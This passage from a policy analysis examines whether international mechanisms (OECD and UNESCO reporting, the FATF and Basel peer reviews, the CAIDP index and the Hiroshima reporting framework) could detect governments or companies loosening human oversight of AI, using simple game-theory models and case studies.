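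The loss from loosening may also depend on whether others loosen. A government that loosens alone attracts attention, while one that follows its neighbours can point to them as precedent. Suppose *p* is 0.8, and *R* is 3 for a jurisdiction that loosens alone but only 1 when both loosen. Each jurisdiction then does best by matching its partner. If the partner loosens, for example, loosening yields 0.2 and keeping yields 0. A shared standard could therefore hold for years and then collapse quickly after one large jurisdiction gives it up.

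Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes reciprocal non-compliance possible. Suppose that each keeps its rule until the other loosens, and then loosens its own permanently. A jurisdiction that loosens first gets 4 once and 1 every year afterwards, instead of 3 every year. It does better by keeping its rule if it values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. If its partner takes two years to notice, the jurisdiction that loosens gets 4 twice, and the threshold rises from a third to about 0.58. Slow reporting therefore favours governments that loosen. The threat is also odd for human oversight, because B would have to remove a protection from its own citizens to punish A.

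### A game in which reassurance can be enough

In the second game, each side does better when both keep their oversight rules than when it alone loosens them. This could happen if foreign buyers trust systems from places with human review, or if a common rule lets a company sell one product in both markets.

| | B keeps | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A loosens** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

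A prefers to keep its rule if B keeps its own, and to loosen it if B loosens. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to B keeping its rule. A's expected payoff is 4*q* if it keeps its rule and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, if it loosens. Keeping is better for A when 4*q* exceeds 2 + *q*, which means *q* is above 2/3.

If A thinks the chances are even, it loosens the rule, because it expects 2.5 from loosening and 2 from keeping it. If a report raises A's estimate to 0.8, A expects 3.2 from keeping the rule and 2.8 from loosening it, so it keeps the rule even though nobody has threatened it.

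Promises alone may not restrain a competitor. If B intends to loosen its rule, it gets 3 when A keeps its own rule and 2 when A loosens too, so B wants A to keep. B therefore has a reason to announce that it will keep its rule, whatever it plans to do. A knows this and should give the announcement little weight. A report can reassure A only if a false one would be harder to write, for instance because an outsider has checked it or because it contains figures that others can test.

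### Telling the games apart

The two games differ most clearly when a government is confident that its competitors are keeping their rules, because it then loosens its own rules in the first game but not in the second. A good test would therefore involve finding cases where a government loosened its rules despite this confidence, and checking whether it expected a competitive gain. The motive matters because a government may also drop a review duty because the duty achieves nothing, which fits neither game.

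In both games a government that loosens oversight has reason to blame its rivals, so companies' behaviour is more informative than ministers' explanations. If developers move staff or product launches to places with lighter oversight and stay there, that is evidence of the first game. If hospitals and banks abroad pay more for systems that allow human review, or refuse to buy others, that is evidence of the second. Lobbying also helps to distinguish the games, because companies that gain from a common rule will ask governments to align their laws, while those that gain from being the exception will ask for an exemption at home. The best evidence would come from a government that was planning to loosen oversight and then received reliable news that its rivals were not. If it dropped the plan, it was probably in the second game.

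Whether a promise without penalties can restrain a competitor may vary by sector. A maker of diagnostic software that sells in thirty countries has much to gain from a single rule on who signs off a diagnosis. A developer racing to release the most capable model may gain from being the only one that can skip a check. If a government is better off keeping its rule whatever others do, the sceptics are right that the instrument isn't why that government keeps it.

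### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In a 2023 talk about her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse said that the United States set up the FATF with the rest of the G7 and a few other European states because it had made money laundering a crime and saw that its banks would be at a disadvantage if other countries did not do the same. The FATF was thus partly a response to the kind of competition in the first game. Its standards are not legally binding. At the time of the talk it had 39 members, and most other countries belonged to regional bodies that had promised to follow its rules.

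The FATF checks countries through mutual evaluation. Experts from other member states assess whether a country has the required laws, grade it on a four-step scale from compliant to non-compliant, and judge how well the laws work in practice. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for listing but first gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, a regional group drafts an action plan with it, and the country goes on the grey list once its government commits to the plan at a high political level. *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025) explains that the country must complete the plan and receive inspectors before it can leave the list. The members then decide by consensus whether to remove it.

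The lists change several times a year. In June 2026, the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to its grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia (FATF, 2026). In October it removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, but warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, Reuters, 2026). *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the American agency that polices financial crime then told banks to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their policies. The FATF also keeps a harsher black list, through which it calls for counter-measures against Iran and North Korea and extra checks on dealings with Burma.

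Listing by the FATF seems to have a large effect on national laws. In 2009, the year before the current listing process began, about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism. About six years later, more than 100 did. Morse estimates that after 60 months, the probability of having such a law is about 25% for a country that has not been listed and almost 100% for one that has. Her earlier article, *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), attributes the effect to market pressure, because banks and investors may restrict capital to countries with poor assessments.

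The FATF lists the countries with the worst gaps, which have the most catching up to do, and tells them what to fix. But catching up would not explain why they overtook the rest. None of the countries that the FATF later listed had a strong law in 2009, compared with about 20% of those it never listed, and Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were slower than many countries that were. The surge also came after the new lists, not right after the attacks of September 2001, when political will was highest, which suggests that listing mattered. Listed countries also get action plans and expert advice, which could explain their progress. Morse's answer is that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking complied fastest, as one would expect if they feared for their access to finance.

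The official figures are also favourable. According to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by Madagascar's financial intelligence agency, SAMIFIN, the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions by October 2024 and publicly identified 112. Of those, 85 had made the necessary reforms and left the process. The FATF itself decides when reforms are sufficient, so these figures are weaker evidence than the comparison with unlisted countries.

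### Do markets really punish listed countries?

Morse found that cross-border bank lending to listed countries fell, but Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned the market explanation. Gaps in the data had reduced Morse's sample from 47 countries to ten. When Case-Ruchala and Nance extended the analysis to all 47, and to 88 countries that the FATF had never listed, the fall was small and statistically insignificant. They found no clear fall in foreign direct investment or World Bank aid either. They argue that banks can consult dozens of other lists and buy risk profiles of individual clients, so banks learn little from a label for a whole country.

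A newer study for the Inter-American Development Bank, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), suggests the opposite. Lagarda and Verastegui looked for a sudden change when the FATF publishes its decision, because banks may already have reacted to news from the evaluation. They found that banking and capital inflows to a listed country fall by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP and recover only 40 to 70% of the loss after the country leaves the list. The effect is concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that trade a lot. This design handles early reactions better than the older studies did, so listing more likely than not does some harm, at least to poorer countries, though how much is still uncertain.

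The dispute matters less for the effect on laws than it seems, because a government deciding whether to comply acts on the cost it expects. In the first game, *R* can therefore be large even if markets would have done little. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), a study from La Trobe University, describes how business and civil society have invoked the economic threat to press governments to comply, and how governments have invoked it to weaken opposition to stricter laws. Morse reports that in the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad became important advocates of reform. Fear of the market gave domestic critics a far better argument than the text of the standard could have. If that fear is exaggerated, however, it may fade as finance ministries learn what listing costs.

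Laws are also easier to change than practice. Ninety-six percent of states comply or largely comply with the FATF's directive to criminalise money laundering, but *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) describes large gaps in enforcement. Leaked documents show banks helping clients to evade the rules, and in field experiments banks often failed to screen customers as the law requires. Banks in wealthy countries were among the worst, even though Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) find that wealth and size are the main factors behind a country's formal compliance, probably because the system is expensive to build.

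### The Basel capital standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for the minimum capital that banks should hold to absorb losses. These standards are not legally binding until members write them into their own law. Capital requirements raise a competitive problem similar to that of human oversight, because a bank with a lower requirement can lend more cheaply than its foreign rivals.

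Since 2012 the committee has sent teams of supervisors to compare each member's rules with the standard, and it publishes a grade. In December 2014 it graded the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second lowest of four grades. Among other deviations, it criticised an exemption for certain derivatives trades, which the EU kept when it wrote the latest version of the standards into law ten years later. In terms of the first game, *p* was close to 1 because the assessors had published the breach in detail, but *R* was small because no large investor was going to avoid European banks over a grade from Basel.

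The latest version dates from December 2017. Members were to apply it from January 2022, but the committee postponed this to January 2023 because of the pandemic. American regulators published a proposal only in July 2023. After heavy lobbying by the banks, a senior Federal Reserve official announced in September 2024 that a revision would reduce the planned increase in capital for the largest banks from about 19% to 9%. The EU applied most of its version in January 2025 but has twice postponed the part on trading, to January 2027. In January 2025 the British regulator postponed its rules to the same date, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do.

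The British decision looks like the second game, because the regulator had planned to apply the standard but waited when it grew less confident that a major competitor would do the same. However, a regulator in the first game that wanted a delay for other reasons would give the same explanation. Britain postponed the whole package rather than abandoning it, which slightly favours the second game. Peer assessment did not help much in either case, because it grades the rules that a country has already adopted, and Britain needed to know what the United States would adopt next.

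### What produced the effect, and why AI is different

The FATF and the Basel Committee both have detailed standards and outside assessors who publish grades, so these features cannot explain why the FATF's grades had so much more effect. The main difference is that the FATF uses bad grades to compile a public list of countries, with known steps for getting off it. Banks have their own reasons to read the list, including fines from national regulators if they fail to screen risky customers. Morse puts such fines at almost $2 billion in 2021, and Standard Chartered has paid $1.1 billion for money laundering and sanctions breaches. The FATF's standards are non-binding for states, but they work partly through binding penalties on banks.

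It also helps that the grey list looks impartial. In *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book, Zerden (2022) notes that the FATF has grey-listed at least eighteen US allies, and that a rival list by the European Commission failed. The FATF can also threaten members with suspension, as it did when Turkey was slow to change its laws.

None of the four AI instruments has a comparable list, and one would probably be less effective for them. Almost every country needs foreign banks to handle its payments, and those banks lose money if they ignore the risk. No one has a similar role in human oversight, though insurers or large foreign customers perhaps could if they became liable for unsupervised systems. At present, investors might just as well reward a country for loosening its rules. Publicity would then do the country less harm, or even benefit it, and the government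 would announce the change itself.

Another difference is the power of the countries involved. Market pressure works best on emerging economies that depend on foreign banks. The jurisdictions that matter most for AI, including the United States, the European Union and China, are more like the EU in the Basel case than the Philippines. They can ignore a bad grade, and smaller countries may follow their lead.

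The FATF studies show that lagging countries adopted new laws under pressure. They do not measure whether pressure stops countries with good laws from weakening them, which a minimum standard has to do. Pressure may well do both, since a country that fears being listed should also fear being listed again. But Panama returned to the list after leaving it, so removal does not guarantee that reforms last or keep pace with the FATF standard.

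Market pressure is also hard to control. Some banks responded to the FATF's lists by leaving small, poor countries, and for a while Vanuatu and Nauru had no foreign bank willing to serve them. Morse thinks the FATF did not foresee this. The FATF (2024) announced that it would normally stop putting the least developed countries forward for review, and it expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists. A similar list for AI might lead foreign suppliers to withdraw even medical software that works well from countries that cannot afford enough trained reviewers.

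Human oversight is also harder to grade than a criminal law. An assessor can quickly tell whether a statute on terrorist financing covers the required offences. The FATF has found it much harder to agree on what makes a system effective, and grading human oversight depends almost entirely on judging effectiveness. To find out whether officials really examine a computer's refusals, an assessor would need to know how long they spend on each file and how often they reverse the result.

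## What do governments report to the OECD and UNESCO?

Neither the OECD nor the UNESCO Recommendation requires governments to supply figures like these. Governments mostly tell the two organisations which AI policies they have adopted. Finding out which safeguards they have dropped is harder and often requires other sources.

### The OECD's report to its Council

The OECD Recommendation does not require adherents to submit national reports. The OECD Council instructed its Digital Policy Committee to report on how adherents implement the text, how widely people know of it and whether it is still relevant. The committee does this through its Working Party on AI Governance, which it set up in 2022. Government delegates sit on both bodies, and governments make up the Council that reads the report. A government that has loosened its oversight rules therefore has a say in drafting the report and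 in responding to it.

In its first report, delivered in 2024, the committee concluded that the Recommendation is a significant and useful reference for national policymaking, that adherents are implementing it, and that it remains fully relevant, though some provisions needed an update. The Council then revised the text. The OECD does not name any country that has fallen behind in its published summary of these conclusions.

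The finding that adherents are implementing the Recommendation also does not rule out a considerable loosening of human oversight. Half of the text is advice to governments on matters such as research funding and skills. A country that funds research generously and trains workers is implementing much of it, even if officials no longer read the refusals that its benefits software produces.

The committee must report again by May 2029, five years after the revision, and at least every ten years after that. It may report sooner, but if a government loosens its rules in June 2029, the committee might not report the change until 2039. In the repeated game, a delay of ten years before the partner notices would raise the threshold from 0.58 to about 0.90. A government would then have to value next year's payoff almost as much as this year's, which is difficult when it faces an election in eighteen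 months. Until a report appears, other governments have to judge for themselves whether a repeal departs from the Principles.

Between reports, the committee is supposed to give governments a forum to exchange experience with the Recommendation. At a meeting, a delegate could ask a colleague why her country abolished a right to human review. Such questions may have some effect, since officials who meet several times a year want to avoid embarrassment. The Council did not provide for stronger measures, such as grades, deadlines for improvement or inspections.

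### The policy database

The OECD launched its online AI Policy Observatory in February 2020. It includes a live database of AI strategies, policies and initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, which countries and other organisations can update themselves. In a typical case, a "national contact point" added the entry for the UNESCO Recommendation on 11 May 2026, and an OECD analyst updated it six days later. UNESCO had adopted the Recommendation four and a half years earlier, though somebody may simply have re-entered an older record.

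The database is a good place to start when looking for what a government has adopted, but much less suitable for finding what it has abandoned. A ministry has good reason to submit a new strategy but little reason to submit a repeal. If it does submit a repeal, it will probably describe it as a measure to support innovation, and a reader would need to know the old law to recognise that the rules had been loosened. An enforcement agency that quietly stops inspecting hospitals has not adopted a policy, so there may be nothing to enter in the database.

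### The OECD.AI Index

In February 2026 the OECD (2026) published the OECD.AI Index, a composite score that measures national AI capabilities and tracks progress in implementing the Recommendation. It is the closest the OECD has come to grading countries on AI policy.

The original plan was more ambitious. The OECD's *AI Index*, an earlier description of the project, describes an Index that would draw on all ten parts of the Recommendation, both the five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI and the five recommendations to governments. It would help policymakers judge how trustworthy and how innovative AI policies were, and it would inform the 2024 review. The finished Index came almost two years after that review. Its abstract focuses on the five recommendations to governments, which cover research and development, the digital ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and the labour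 market, and international co-operation.

Human oversight appears in the other half of the text, in principles 1.2 and 1.4. The OECD (2026) grouped the Index's 28 indicators under the five recommendations, so a country receives no separate result for oversight. An indicator could still capture some aspect of it, most plausibly under the third component, on the policy environment. However, the recommendation behind that component is also the one a minister who wants fewer checks could quote.

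Even an indicator devoted to human review would have a small effect on the total score. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 28 indicators ran from 0 to 100 and counted equally, and that one of them measured human review. A country that abolished review and fell from 100 to 0 on this indicator would lose about 3.6 points overall. It could make up the loss by gaining 20 points on each of five other indicators, for instance through more research funding. The OECD also estimates missing values. This is normal practice for a composite score, but a government that stopped publishing figures on oversight would therefore not necessarily score lower.

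The OECD does not intend the Index as a ranking or an absolute measure of implementation, and it advises care in comparing years because the indicators may change. This caution is sensible, but it also lets a government whose score has fallen attribute the fall to the indicators. The OECD updates the Index every year. The first results cover 2023 and 2024, according to the Ukrainian National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026). The Index covers only OECD members for now, so adherents such as Brazil and Egypt have no score.

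### UNESCO's reports from member states

Applying UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is voluntary, but UNESCO's constitution requires member states to report on what they have done about it, at times the General Conference decides. The usual interval is four years. Counted from the Recommendation's adoption in 2021, that means reports in 2025 and 2029, and the United States will have left UNESCO before the second.

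Each government writes its own report. UNESCO's secretariat condenses the reports into a summary, which the Executive Board examines and the General Conference discusses. A state that has done nothing can meet its reporting duty by saying so, and a state that has repealed a right to human review can describe the safeguards it still has. Nobody in this procedure is responsible for checking a report against the country's laws or for ruling that a state has departed from the Recommendation. Because the summary covers close to 200 countries, delegates to the General Conference are unlikely to learn that one of them has repealed a clause.

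In paragraphs 131 to 134 of the Recommendation, UNESCO leaves most of the monitoring to states. It asks them to monitor and evaluate their AI ethics policies credibly and transparently, let all affected groups take part, and consider setting up a body for this purpose, such as an ethics commission or observatory. A commission could protect human oversight better than UNESCO or the OECD, because it would know the national law and could respond to a bill within weeks. But the government that wants the bill would normally appoint the commission's members and pay its staff.

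UNESCO also has trouble following up its own decisions. Gaeimelwe Goitsemang, an inspector at the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, reviewed the organisation using about 120 interview meetings and several surveys. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026) criticises the lack of a central system for tracking decisions, which makes it harder for the governing bodies to monitor what happens to them. This finding is about UNESCO as a whole, not the AI Recommendation in particular, but it makes it less likely that a critical remark in the General Conference would lead to anything.

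### Readiness and impact assessments

UNESCO puts more work into a second instrument, the Readiness Assessment Methodology. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) reported that more than 70 countries were carrying out such an assessment by November 2025. A national team consults experts and other interested groups in the country and gathers information on five dimensions: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. UNESCO then works with the government on policy recommendations and offers to help close the gaps. The reports are public. For example, the UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) appeared in November 2025.

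These assessments give details that the OECD's general findings lack. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44% in towns. In Senegal, agricultural and environmental AI tools trained only on data from French-speaking cities worked badly in the countryside. In Chile, the assessors found that ministries did not coordinate well on data and little was known about how technology affected vulnerable groups. Indonesia spends 0.2% of its GDP on research and development.

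None of the findings UNESCO selected for its submission is about human oversight, perhaps because the UN commission had asked about science and innovation. Still, assessors use the method to diagnose what a country needs to use AI well, and the obvious advice for a country with few AI laws is to write some. Under the legal dimension, they could notice that people have no right to a human review. They are less likely to notice that people used to have one, unless they look for the earlier law.

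Donors also influence which countries take part. A foundation created by the American publisher Patrick J. McGovern paid for assessments in 15 countries over three projects and also supported the OECD.AI Index. Japan has funded assessments in 24 countries, with an emphasis on Africa and small island states. The European Commission supports work in 18. This is a reasonable use of aid money, because these countries have the most to gain from advice. But the jurisdictions with the most oversight rules to loosen are mostly rich and need UNESCO's help less.

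A bad result leads to more assistance, so governments have less to lose by reporting honestly than they do under the FATF's system. UNESCO therefore probably learns more, though a government that has loosened its rules on purpose does not want assistance.

The Ethical Impact Assessment, UNESCO's other tool, covers individual AI systems. A city that plans to buy software for detecting benefit fraud can use it to check the project against the Recommendation's principles, including human oversight, before signing the contract. The European Commission's project is also trying out this tool. The assessment could reveal that an agency is removing the human reviewer while the law stays the same, which the other mechanisms would almost certainly miss. However, agencies carry out the assessment themselves, and one that has already decided to save money on reviewers has little reason to begin.

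### Scores from outside

Independent groups can be blunter than organisations that depend on their member governments. The most extensive scores come from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy organisation that has published an annual index since 2021. Its researchers, many of whom are taking part in its training courses, write a report on each country, rate it on twelve metrics and place it in one of five tiers. The 2026 edition has 1,739 pages and covers 90 countries.

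It is not entirely clear how much human oversight contributes to the rating. An article about the index in Herald Business, a South Korean outlet, lists meaningful human oversight among the criteria, but oversight is not among the twelve metrics that CAIDP's director, Marc Rotenberg, presented in May 2026. These include whether a country has an independent AI agency, provides for algorithmic transparency, and has implemented the OECD Principles and the UNESCO Recommendation (Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*). Oversight presumably counts as part of implementing those two texts. If so, a country that abolished human review could lose part of its score on one or two of the twelve metrics.

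At least four of the twelve metrics measure whether a government has endorsed a particular document: the OECD Principles, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and a set of privacy guidelines. A government can repeal any number of its domestic rules and keep these points, as long as it does not withdraw its endorsements.

The results for Japan and South Korea show how much this can matter. In December 2024, South Korea's parliament passed a comprehensive AI law that requires human rights impact assessments for high-impact systems. The law took effect in January 2026, but in that year's index the country fell from the first tier to the second for the first time. Japan has a much lighter law without strong sanctions but stayed in the first tier, partly because it had signed the Council of Europe treaty. CAIDP, which had campaigned for the treaty, urges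 South Korea to sign it too. Herald Business's article describes South Korea's lower rating as a sign that countries must move from commitments to implementation. That is an odd reading, because South Korea fell despite having the stronger law.

The United States, which CAIDP downgraded to the third tier in 2026, is the best candidate for a country whose score fell because it weakened human oversight. Rotenberg attributes the downgrade to the Trump administration's withdrawal from international AI commitments, its revocation of President Biden's executive order on AI and its retreat from global leadership. Elsewhere in the same presentation he mentions that the administration rolled back requirements for algorithmic accountability and transparency, but he does not single out human oversight as a reason for the downgrade. *States help buoy US’s ranking in global AI policy index* (Whitford,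 2026), which is apparently about the same index, suggests that state laws may have prevented a larger fall.

The United Kingdom is a counterexample. It remained in the first tier in 2026, although a 2025 act of Parliament had widened the circumstances in which software may make significant decisions about people by itself. Canada is also in the first tier, although its AI bill never became law. Rotenberg says that countries which exclude civil society from policymaking cannot reach the first tier, and CAIDP could make human oversight a condition in the same way. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) already recommends human oversight throughout the life of an AI system, including a "Termination Obligation", a duty to shut down a system that people can no longer control.

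Governments pay some attention to these scores. In 2021 South Korea's science minister announced that the country had reached the first tier. A government that advertises a good rating makes it easier for the opposition to ask about a worse one. For South Korea, though, the simplest way to improve a worse rating would be to sign the treaty, which would not necessarily change how anyone there supervises an AI system.

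The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto instead selects promises from each G7 summit and checks what every member did about them before the next one. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. This is closer to what defenders of human oversight need, because the researchers check a specific promise within a specific year. But a member can loosen its oversight rules without affecting its score if the summit communiqué contains no promise to maintain human oversight, or if the researchers don't select that promise.

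### Complaints about companies

The OECD has one procedure in which an outsider can start a case. It belongs to the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, an older set of recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as labour rights, bribery and the environment. The Guidelines do not bind companies, but the governments behind them have a binding duty to maintain a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints. (The contact points that add entries to the AI policy database have a different job.)

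A trade union, a campaign group or an affected person can complain that a multinational company has not observed the Guidelines. The office first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination and, if it does, offers to mediate. At the end it publishes a statement, whether or not the two sides reach an agreement, and it can add recommendations to the company. It cannot impose a fine or order compensation, and the company can refuse to take part.

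In January 2026 the OECD's digital policy and investment committees approved the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD (2026)). The OECD uses "due diligence" to mean that a company looks for harm connected with its business, prevents or reduces it, checks whether its measures work, informs the public and helps to remedy the damage it has caused. Such guidance could make an AI complaint easier to argue, because a complainant may be able to point to something more specific that a careful company would have done, instead of having to persuade the office that a general duty to avoid harm includes keeping a human reviewer.

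Complaints under this procedure can be made only against companies, so no one can use it against a government for changing its laws. In the housing benefit example, the claimants could not complain about the ministry or parliament, but they could complain about the firm that supplied the software if it is a multinational. The firm would reply that the law no longer requires anyone to check a refusal. That would not settle the matter, because under the Guidelines a company may have to do more than national law demands, as long as it does not break that law.

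The standard for the company stays the same when a parliament weakens its own law, so in principle it can serve as a minimum whatever national rules require. This is an advantage over the other mechanisms. However, a government runs the office that handles the complaint. If that government repealed the review duty, its officials may hesitate to recommend that a company restore the reviews.

### Would anyone identify a repeal?

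| Mechanism | Who supplies the information | How often | Does it cover human oversight? | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD report to Council | A committee of government delegates | By May 2029, then at least every ten years | As part of the principles | No set consequence |
| OECD policy database | Governments and other organisations, with updates by OECD analysts | Continuously | If somebody enters a relevant policy | No set consequence |
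| OECD.AI Index | The OECD, from existing and new data | Yearly | It has no component of its own | A lower score, which the OECD does not treat as a ranking |
| UNESCO member state reports | Governments | Usually every four years | As part of the Recommendation | Discussion in UNESCO's governing bodies |
| UNESCO readiness assessment | A national team working with UNESCO | When a government takes part | Possibly, under the legal dimension | Policy advice and assistance |
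| CAIDP index | Outside researchers | Yearly | Not as one of the twelve metrics | A lower tier and some publicity |
| National Contact Points | Complainants and companies | When somebody complains | For multinational companies only | Mediation and a public statement |

Suppose the housing benefit repeal takes effect in January 2027. CAIDP's researchers could describe it in their next country report, though the country might well keep its tier. If the OECD takes as long with the data as it did for the first edition, an Index with figures for 2027 would appear in early 2029, and no component would specifically cover what changed. The OECD committee's report and the country's next report to UNESCO would also fall in 2029, after the software had been sending out unreviewed refusals for two years. In both reports, the ministry would be describing its own reform.

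An outside researcher is therefore the most likely to identify the repeal, followed by a complainant, who is noticeably less likely to do so. The official mechanisms could confirm the repeal but probably would not call it a departure from the Recommendations, so *p* would be low for all of these mechanisms in the first game.

The official reports also come too late to prevent it, because they all cover what governments have already done. A critical report in 2029 might help restore the review duty, but it can't help a committee chair who has to decide in 2026 whether to schedule the bill.

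Without creating a new organisation, governments could give earlier notice through the OECD's working party, which already meets to exchange experience. They could agree to tell it, before the final vote, about any bill that would repeal, narrow or delay a requirement of human review. World Trade Organization members already do something similar when they notify each other of draft technical regulations and allow time for comments. Trading partners read those drafts closely because a new product standard can cost their exporters money. Fewer governments would have a reason to read about another country's benefit refusals. Campaigners and journalists would have to do most of the reading, so the notices would need to be public.

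## What do companies report under the Hiroshima framework?

Companies that use the Hiroshima reporting framework report to the OECD in more detail and more often than governments do. An organisation that develops or uses advanced AI fills in a voluntary questionnaire on how it follows the G7's Hiroshima code, and the OECD publishes the answers online under the organisation's name. By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026.

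### How the procedure works

According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, the questions fall under seven themes, from risk evaluation and security to research spending, which together cover the code's eleven actions. Organisations can file at any time and should file again at least once every twelve months. They attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge.

The OECD does not verify the answers companies submit, as it states in a disclaimer beside the published reports. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff check whether the company is based in an eligible country, whether it has answered every question, and whether its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. If a company falsely claimed that an employee approves every payment its software makes, the OECD would publish the claim unchanged.

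The framework has a mild formal penalty. The OECD lists participants on its website under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process), and it may remove a company that acts inconsistently with its report or knowingly supplied false information. But somebody else would have to discover the discrepancy, and the company would lose only its listing. In the first game, both *p* and *R* would be small.

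The OECD may also remove a company that goes more than a year without reporting, which is much easier to establish. Of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025, nine had gone more than a year without reporting again by the end of November 2026, including Amazon, SoftBank and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs.

Some developers could not take part. To be eligible in January 2026, an organisation had to come from an OECD country, an adherent to the OECD Recommendation or a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative partnered with the OECD. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) counts 13 countries that support the Hiroshima process but whose companies could not report. One was the United Arab Emirates, where two of the organisations that made the Seoul commitments are based.

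### The first version

The OECD launched the framework in February 2025. Its *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists the nineteen organisations that filed reports in the first round, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a South Korean preparatory school. Six more filed reports before the end of the year.

This version of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions, most of them open, but none about whether people can approve, interrupt or override what a system does. The closest was about how an organisation has built AI risk management into its governance. The omission is understandable, because the G7 did not mention human oversight in the code either, but as a result the 2025 reports contain little about the subject unless a company volunteered something.

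In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 36 of the 39 answers refer the reader to the Transparency Hub on the company's website. On governance, Anthropic replied that it is a public benefit corporation and pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its frontier safety framework. It reported that all employees hear about this policy when they join, but not who can halt a release or switch off a model, though the policy itself may specify this. Anthropic can edit the hub at any time, so readers who follow the links in the April 2025 report will see the hub's current contents, which may differ from what it contained when the report was published.

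Other companies wrote far more. Bogen and colleagues list 10 pages for Anthropic, 28 for Google, 30 for OpenAI and 60 for Microsoft. They found that some developers of large models wrote at length about their governance but stayed vague about how their policies work in practice. These companies face the most public scrutiny and are best able to answer in detail. Telecommunications and IT service companies came closer to describing who decides. They wrote about ethics committees, legal review and a hierarchy of oversight, but said little about the risks of the most advanced models.

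In the 24 reports the study covers, companies often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would let an outsider judge the results. The OECD contributed to this by phrasing many questions as "Does your organisation do X?", which encourages companies to answer yes. The study comes from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, but the study's findings are not favourable to them.

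The OECD's own assessment (2025) was more favourable. It concluded that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate risks. The claim of increasing sophistication is hard to support with unverified reports that have no earlier round to compare them with.

### Version 2.0

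The version that the OECD launched on 28 May 2026 distinguishes between companies that develop models, companies that build applications on them and organisations that deploy AI systems, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for a description. Bogen and colleagues had recommended both changes in January.

The OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* now covers human oversight in several places. It requires organisations to describe how they decide to deploy a model or system, including who has the authority to decide and who must sign off. Organisations that use AI agents must say which kinds of control they apply, and one box covers "human oversight or interruptibility mechanisms". Another box, in a question about monitoring after release, covers the ability to interrupt an agent partway through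 a series of actions, override its permission to use certain tools or revoke authority delegated to it.

The ability to interrupt agents is more concrete than anything on oversight in the code that the questionnaire is supposed to monitor. Companies can argue about what is "appropriate", but whether a company has a way to interrupt its agents is a yes-or-no question.

The box for human oversight is too broad, however. The OECD gives three examples of what it covers: approval for sensitive actions, a route for referring problems to someone more senior, and an interface for interrupting the agent. Suppose an online retailer's agents order stock, and the retailer ticks the box because an employee must approve every order above €10,000. A year later it abolishes the approvals but keeps a stop button that nobody has yet pressed. It can tick the same box again, whereas three separate boxes would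 show that it had dropped the most demanding form of oversight and kept one that takes almost no effort.

The question about deployment is more useful for detecting when a company loosens its oversight. If a company reports in 2026 that its head of safety must approve each release, and in 2027 mentions only an advisory committee, anyone who compares the two answers will notice the change. This depends on the first answer being specific, since "A cross-functional team reviews each release" would fit almost any arrangement.

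The OECD asks who can stop an agent and whether users know that they are dealing with AI. Neither version of its questionnaire covers whether a person harmed by an automated decision, such as a claimant refused housing benefit by software, can have someone review it.

### What organisations say about their agents

Between June and September 2026 the OECD received 31 reports on the new form. According to the OECD, 26 of the organisations build or deploy agents. Of these, 20 report specific practices for identifying risks from agents, and 16 describe how they address agents when managing risks over a system's life. The six that report no specific practices for identifying these risks may assess agents in the same way as other software, or may have left a box empty by mistake.

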